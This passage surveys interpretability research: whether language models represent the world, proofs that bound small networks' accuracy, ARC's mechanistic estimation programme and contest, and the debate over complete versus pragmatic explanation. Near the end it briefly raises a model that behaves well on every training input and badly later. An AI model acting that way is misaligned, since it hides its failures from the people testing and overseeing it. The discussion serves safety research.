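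The octopus argument is strongest if content can come only from causal contact or from signals that carry information about an object. Some philosophers have therefore hoped that structural correspondence could give the octopus another way to represent the world. Williams thinks a new form of the objection still applies. If content depends on success at a task, and every task is turning text into text, it's hard to see how the world beyond the text could matter to success.

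Williams answers by asking what counts as success for a language model. Biological accounts often judge a behavior's success by its history. A frog snaps at small black moving things, but this habit survived because such things were usually flies, so catching a pellet counts as a failure. For a language model, the corresponding history is training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, and the feedback depends only on which token came next in the text. Many models are then trained further on ratings from people, who prefer helpful and true answers.

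If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, a purely pretrained model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at its task, because "Warsaw" would remain the most likely continuation, but a model whose task is to give true answers would fail. Williams concludes that matching the world matters directly to success on some of the second model's tasks, although its inputs and outputs are still text. A pretrained model might also represent the world as a step towards predicting text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes. Chen, Gan and colleagues scored purely pretrained models on true answers, but on Williams's view they should have scored them on probable ones.

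This reply shows that seeing only text does not, in principle, rule out content about the world. A doubtful reader can still question the case of human ratings, because raters who have not heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw" too. Their feedback tracks their beliefs, and it tracks the truth only as far as they are well informed.

Williams's test of changing the geometry would still be informative in that case, because it compares two specific matches, one with the world and one with text, and does not depend on perfect raters.

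If content depends on history, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to produce an exact physical copy of a person. On a strict historical account, the states of this "Swampman" have no content, because nothing selected them for anything. Likewise, if a file of random numbers happened to equal a trained model's weights, every probe, ablation and swap would give the same results on both, but on this account only the trained model would represent anything. Landau and Keren favour Shea's more moderate position that such a system has no settled content at first but acquires it through interaction with its surroundings, as feedback stabilises what works.

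### What convergence between models would show

Different models often arrive at similar geometry, and some researchers see this as evidence that the models represent reality itself. Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models converge because they all approximate one underlying reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They measured how similar each model's activations are for every pair of inputs and compared these patterns between models, much as Laakso and Cottrell had compared distances. The patterns were more similar among larger and more capable models, even when some worked with images and others with text.

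The convergence may be smaller than it first appeared. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues proved in 2026 that larger models have more opportunities for accidental agreement. For example, a researcher might report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the best match will tend to be higher for the larger models by chance alone. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for scale, many of the reported alignments disappeared. More modest, local agreement remained, and they called their alternative view "Aristotelian".

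Strong convergence, if real, would count against coincidence, because independent models are unlikely to reach the same geometry by accident. It would also suggest that the geometry depends more on the data or the task than on the random starting weights. But models trained on similar text could converge on the patterns of that text. If writers often mention Sydney and Australia together, every model may place the two close together because of that habit.

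Agreement between a text model and a model trained only on images is more informative, since the image model was not trained on those word patterns. The world is one obvious shared source of the agreement. Another is human interest, because people tend to photograph the same things they write about and to omit the same things from both.

Landau and Keren's main objection would apply even to perfect convergence. Suppose that dogs activate a particular state in each of two models, and that horses in poor light activate it too. The models' geometries agree on every input, including the horses, but this agreement cannot show whether both models misrepresent the horses as dogs or both correctly represent a broader category. To call the response an error, a researcher would have to find out what later layers do with the state and which of its effects helped the models succeed.

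## Verifying a complete description of a small network

A complete description of how a network works should let researchers work out the network's accuracy without running it on every input. Researchers can therefore test a description by how short a proof of the network's accuracy it makes possible, or by how well it predicts that accuracy with a given amount of computation.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

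In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. The researchers measured the networks' average accuracy exactly, at 99.92 per cent, by running them on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

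Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. The claim that accuracy is at least zero is true of any network and takes no computation to prove. An explanation is useful if it lets researchers prove a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than running every input. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) needed to calculate the bound.

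All the networks work in roughly the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4. For the input 20, 21, 20, 20, the 21 gets 3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 53 per cent of the attention, which is just enough to make 21 the output.

The first shortcut works because the head's output is a weighted average. Take the input 5, 9, 40, 12, where 40 is the largest number and 12 comes last. Gross and colleagues prove that the network must get this input right if it gets two simpler groups of inputs right, one that uses only 40, 12 and 5 and one that uses only 40, 12 and 9. Mixing 5 and 9 cannot do more harm than the worse of the two alone. The researchers therefore check triples of numbers instead of quadruples and assume the least favourable order, which makes the proof about four million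 times shorter.

Shortening the verification further means not checking every triple, which requires using more of the explanation. Attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, so all numbers well below the largest can be treated as a single case under worst-case assumptions.

| Proof | FLOPs | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
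| Check triples | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Check pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Check pairs, with a simplified attention matrix | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The last column counts the numbers that the explanation leaves open and someone has to look up. Running every input leaves open 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers in total. Gross and colleagues built 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers open. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying because they did not understand how the weights produce the copy, so they had to multiply the matrices out.

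The faithfulness of a simplification matters as well as the length of the proof. Some of the simplified proofs replace the attention matrix with its single largest component. With the same proof strategy, the provable accuracy was higher for networks whose real matrix was closer to that simplification. This evidence is only suggestive, because the same team designed all the strategies and all the networks do one easy task.

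### How unexplained error accumulates

A proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 points to the right answer when the largest number is even and 0 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A researcher who bounds the two parts separately adds their minimums and gets 0, even though those minimums occur on different inputs. Gross and colleagues fixed a problem of this kind by moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the 70 per cent in the table would have been 35 per cent.

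The trick works only if someone knows how the two parts vary together, and often nobody does. The attention matrix is a product of several smaller matrices, and simplifying the product directly causes little error. But when the researchers simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proved accuracy useless.

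Worst-case error bounds get looser as networks get deeper. Suppose each layer can at most triple the error that reaches it and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers, the worst-case error is about 295, even if the real error never exceeds 0.1. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, human-readable reason why small errors don't build up. A proof can't assume that errors stay small without such a reason.

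### Modular addition and group operations

Later work applied the standard to networks that researchers thought they already understood. The classic example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Modulo 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11, because 70 − 59 = 11. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer does this by placing numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues then described a variant, the "pizza" algorithm, in which the network averages the points for the two inputs. The average of points at 40 and 100 degrees lies at 70 degrees, but the answer is at 140, so the MLP has to double the angle. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by trying every input, but neither group explained how the MLP does it.

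Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the MLP approximates an integral. Each neuron supplies the area of one thin rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t), for φ from −π to π

Here *s* is the angle of the averaged point and *t* is the angle of a candidate answer. The result is largest when *t* equals 2*s*, the angle of the right answer.

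With this account, Yip and colleagues could bound the error of the approximation from the weights alone. For the four circles in their main network, they proved upper bounds of 48 to 70 per cent on the relative error. The true error, which they measured by running every input, was 3 to 5 per cent. The rectangles crowd together in some places and leave gaps in others. The resulting errors partly cancel, but the researchers found no way to include this cancellation in the bound without a lot of computation. Any bound under 100 per cent still shows that the account contains information about the weights.

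They also noticed that the pizza account had left out a second, weaker frequency that the neurons carry, usually twice the main one. When two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, their average is at the centre and the signal vanishes. The second frequency helps the network in exactly these cases.

Group operations are a harder test, because researchers had published rival explanations. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as both in turn. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks represent rearrangements as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues proposed a different algorithm for the same kind of network, based on families of rearrangements (cosets)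 that a neuron responds to in the same way.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) offer a third account that incorporates both sets of observations, and use proofs to compare it with the coset account. They build an idealised network from an explanation, prove that it gives the right answers, and bound how much the real network can differ from it. If the idealised network scores the right answer 10 points above any other, and this margin can differ by at most 8 points in the real network, the real network is also right. Under their own account, the idealised network is so symmetrical that a single run checks it on all 14,400 inputs.

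The coset account gave a bound of zero for all 100 networks. The new account gave a bound of at least 95 per cent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. It gave no useful bound for roughly half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many of the networks actually departed from the account, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires.

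Causal interventions had not exposed such gaps. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset account, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that account cannot hold. A high bound from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a bound of zero doesn't rule the explanation out, because the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the coset account.

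*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach because it scores accuracy and simplicity together, whatever method produced the explanation. But the approach is laborious because researchers have written each proof by hand for a single task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could build a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents reconstruct many layers at once. The error bound grows as it passes from layer to layer, as in the example above. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the paper obtains a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

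Much of the error comes from several latents acting together on the same neuron, so the paper adds a training penalty that concentrates each neuron's input on one latent. In one layer, with a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest latent at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder.

For language models, formal guarantees remain local. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how much an SAE or transcoder can differ from the model when synonyms replace words in a given sentence. Training an SAE for this purpose reduced this bound by about 90 per cent in one layer of GPT-2. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest latents were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. They analyse each layer separately because current verification software cannot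 handle the whole model.

### Estimates instead of proofs

An estimate, unlike a proof, may assume that unexplained errors mostly cancel. It could be wrong, but it remains useful beyond the first few layers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, has built its programme on estimates of this kind. A researcher or an algorithm deduces a mechanistic estimate from a network's structure, without generalising from sample runs.

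ARC is mainly interested in failures too rare to turn up in samples. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so nobody could run enough samples to see it. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million samples and multiply the results.

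*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, explains two ways to judge a mechanistic estimate. The first is to measure its squared error against the compute it uses. The baseline is random sampling, which is hard to beat. For a network that is right 95 per cent of the time, a thousand random inputs give the accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling with the same compute.

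The second way is surprise accounting. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. A researcher adds up the surprise of every check that the explanation relies on, then adds the surprise that remains in the network's accuracy once the explanation is known. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, which measures how far training had to narrow down the possible networks.

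### Ten parameters

The smallest network that ARC works through reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and must give the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two hidden neurons, two output scores and ten weights. ARC built a perfect version by hand. After reading the first number, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After reading the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). For the input 5, 3, the neurons go from (5, 0) to (0, 2). The output scores are −2 and 2, so the network picks the second position, where the 3 is.

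The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. Let D be the second score minus the first, which should be positive when x₁ is the smaller number. The network has only ReLUs and no biases, so the plane of possible inputs divides into slices that meet at the origin, like a pie. Within each slice,

D = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from slice to slice. There are six slices. Four of them lie entirely on one side of the line x₀ = x₁, and only one hidden neuron is active there at the end. In each of these, the larger coefficient is the one that gives D the right sign throughout, so the network makes no mistakes.

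The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two slices, where both neurons are active. In these slices, D changes sign where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, so the network is perfect only if a₀ and a₁ are equal. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

The error rate follows from this. The network's boundary has a slope that differs from 1 by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, a small change in slope turns a line by half that amount in radians, so each of the two slices contains a sliver of about 1/4,096 of a radian where the network is wrong. The inputs come from a distribution in which every direction is equally likely, and a full turn is 2π radians. The error rate is therefore

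(2 × 1/4,096) / 2π = 1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate, because the network makes an error on only about one in 13,000 random inputs.

ARC counts the surprise as follows:

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger than 1 in size | 14 bits |
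| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four slices without errors | 4 bits |
| The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two slices, at 11 bits each | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The calculation is nearly exact, so almost no surprise remains in the accuracy itself. ARC considers it plausible that training also supplied about 40 bits, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the only firm limit on it is the total size of the weights, which is 320 bits if each weight takes 32.

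The total also depends on how efficiently one arranges the checks. In the four slices without errors, the ratio of a₀ to a₁ is the size of one of the weights between hidden neurons. The first 14 checks already determine which coefficient is larger, so 36 bits would be enough.

### Thirty-two parameters, and 432

The number of slices grows exponentially with the number of steps, so if they were checked one by one, the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights. The next network reads three numbers, has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries among the weights to reduce the number of checks, and their estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling. They believe they "more-or-less" fully understand this network, but are less sure than with the first.

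The largest network on which the researchers have spent substantial effort reads ten numbers and has 16 hidden neurons, 432 parameters and an accuracy of 95.3 per cent. They found clear features in five of the hidden neurons. Two of these neurons track the largest number so far. One holds the maximum up to the previous number, and the other holds any increase from the latest number. After the inputs 3 and 7, they hold 3 and 4. If the next number is 5, they hold 7 and 0.

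The other three neurons build on this pair. One holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest number, which is 2 in the example. Two more hold a similar gap but leave one recent number out of the maximum. Such leave-one-out maximums are useful because the maximum drops only when one leaves out the largest number, and it drops to the second largest.

ARC's researchers then designed a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99 per cent accuracy, better than the trained network. This shows how a network could do the task, but not how the trained network does it, because most of the trained network's neurons have no counterpart in the designed one. The trained network's other 11 neurons are mostly more densely connected than the five already described, and even those five descriptions are only approximate, with larger errors for the more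 complex neurons. Nothing in this analysis yields a good estimate of the trained network's 95.3 per cent accuracy, so the network is not understood by either of ARC's measures.

ARC posed an open challenge to produce the missing estimate. The estimate must perform as well as random sampling on this network, averaged over noisy versions of its weights so that nobody succeeds by luck. Volunteers have since described more of the circuit, including differences between inputs where the largest number comes before the second largest and inputs where it comes after. They have not yet turned these descriptions into an estimate that competes with sampling.

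The network has only 432 parameters. Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for networks with almost twenty times as many, which find the largest of four numbers. A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to explain. Sixteen neurons that feed back into one another for ten steps are harder to explain than one attention head that gives more weight to large numbers.

### Untrained networks and a public contest

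ARC hopes to make estimates for trained networks by starting with untrained ones and updating the estimate as training adds structure. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), ARC aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without any example of one, and then to train the network to reduce that estimate.

The first stage has gone fairly well. If a neuron's weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after a ReLU is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, which can be calculated without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) carries such calculations through a whole network by tracking averages, covariances and higher-order statistics from layer to layer, extending earlier methods that stopped at covariances. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation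 for wide random MLPs*, reports that for random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matches the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method works less well for deeper networks.

In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited the public to predict the average outputs of random networks, using any method within a fixed limit on computation. ARC expected the best algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. But in Phase 1, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, an announcement from AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest.

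In *predicting a network without running*, the entrant jamesrahenry reports that a team measured the limit of the standard formula-based approach by replacing each of its approximations with the true value. Even this version would have ranked only about fifth. The entrant's own tests suggest that formulas beat sampling on wide, shallow networks but lose to it on deep, narrow ones. The organisers chose networks with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons for Phase 2 to give formulas a better chance. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026.

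ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic method always beats sampling by enough to make its total squared error finite when summed over ever larger budgets. For sampling, that total is infinite, because the squared error after *N* samples shrinks like 1/N, and 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model found and that they verified in the proof language Lean. It disproves one precise version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false, but it does not refute the weaker matching sampling principle.

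In defining understanding, ARC had hoped to replace the informally defined term "mechanistic" with a property that a computer can check, namely beating sampling by this margin. Hilton and colleagues now consider the person-year they spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake, partly because they could have foreseen that AI systems would soon be able to settle it.

### Is complete description the right goal?

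Researchers disagree about whether to pursue full understanding. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote one of the classic analyses of modular addition, takes the pragmatic side. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why their team had moved away from complete reverse engineering. They accept partial knowledge if it helps, and they now pick problems that bear on the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on tasks with checkable results, and try simple methods first.

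Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the other side a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argued that the field is making steady progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful. Gao pointed to networks trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, which have much smaller circuits for simple tasks.

ARC sides with the ambitious camp but thinks its researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to do the same for a network with 432 parameters. A pragmatist could instead conclude that if skilled researchers cannot fully explain a network this small, complete descriptions of models with billions of parameters are unlikely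 to arrive in time to be useful.

The strongest reply on the ambitious side is that some failures never show up in tests. Pragmatic researchers judge a tool by how well it works on known cases. Hilton worries about a model that behaves well on every training input and badly later, and for such a model there may be no known cases. This is a good reason to want mechanistic estimates, but it is not evidence that anyone can produce them for large trained networks, and so far nobody has.

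Other critics object to the reductionism itself. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), compare AI models to other complex systems, such as brains and the weather, whose behaviour scientists do not explain part by part. They recommend studying high-level patterns in a model's representations instead.

An experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording supports this suspicion. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated chip whose every transistor and connection they knew. When they removed transistors one at a time, they found some that only the game *Donkey Kong* seemed to need. But those transistors perform general operations not specific to the game, so ablation gave a misleading account of the chip even with complete knowledge of its parts.

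Under both standards, as the critics argue, a list of parts is not an explanation. Someone who knows only the weights can prove how the network behaves only by running every input, which is the longest possible proof. Engineers designed the chip to have a short description in terms of adders and registers, so the experiment shows that the methods failed to find a description that exists. No engineer designed the 432-parameter network, and it may have no description that is both short and accurate.

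Neyman and colleagues expect the structure of most networks to be far too complex for people to follow, and an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. They therefore aim for "full, algorithmic understanding", in which another program reads the explanation and calculates an estimate. ARC calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not a form of interpretability. If it succeeds, engineers could learn how often a network will fail even if no one could explain why.
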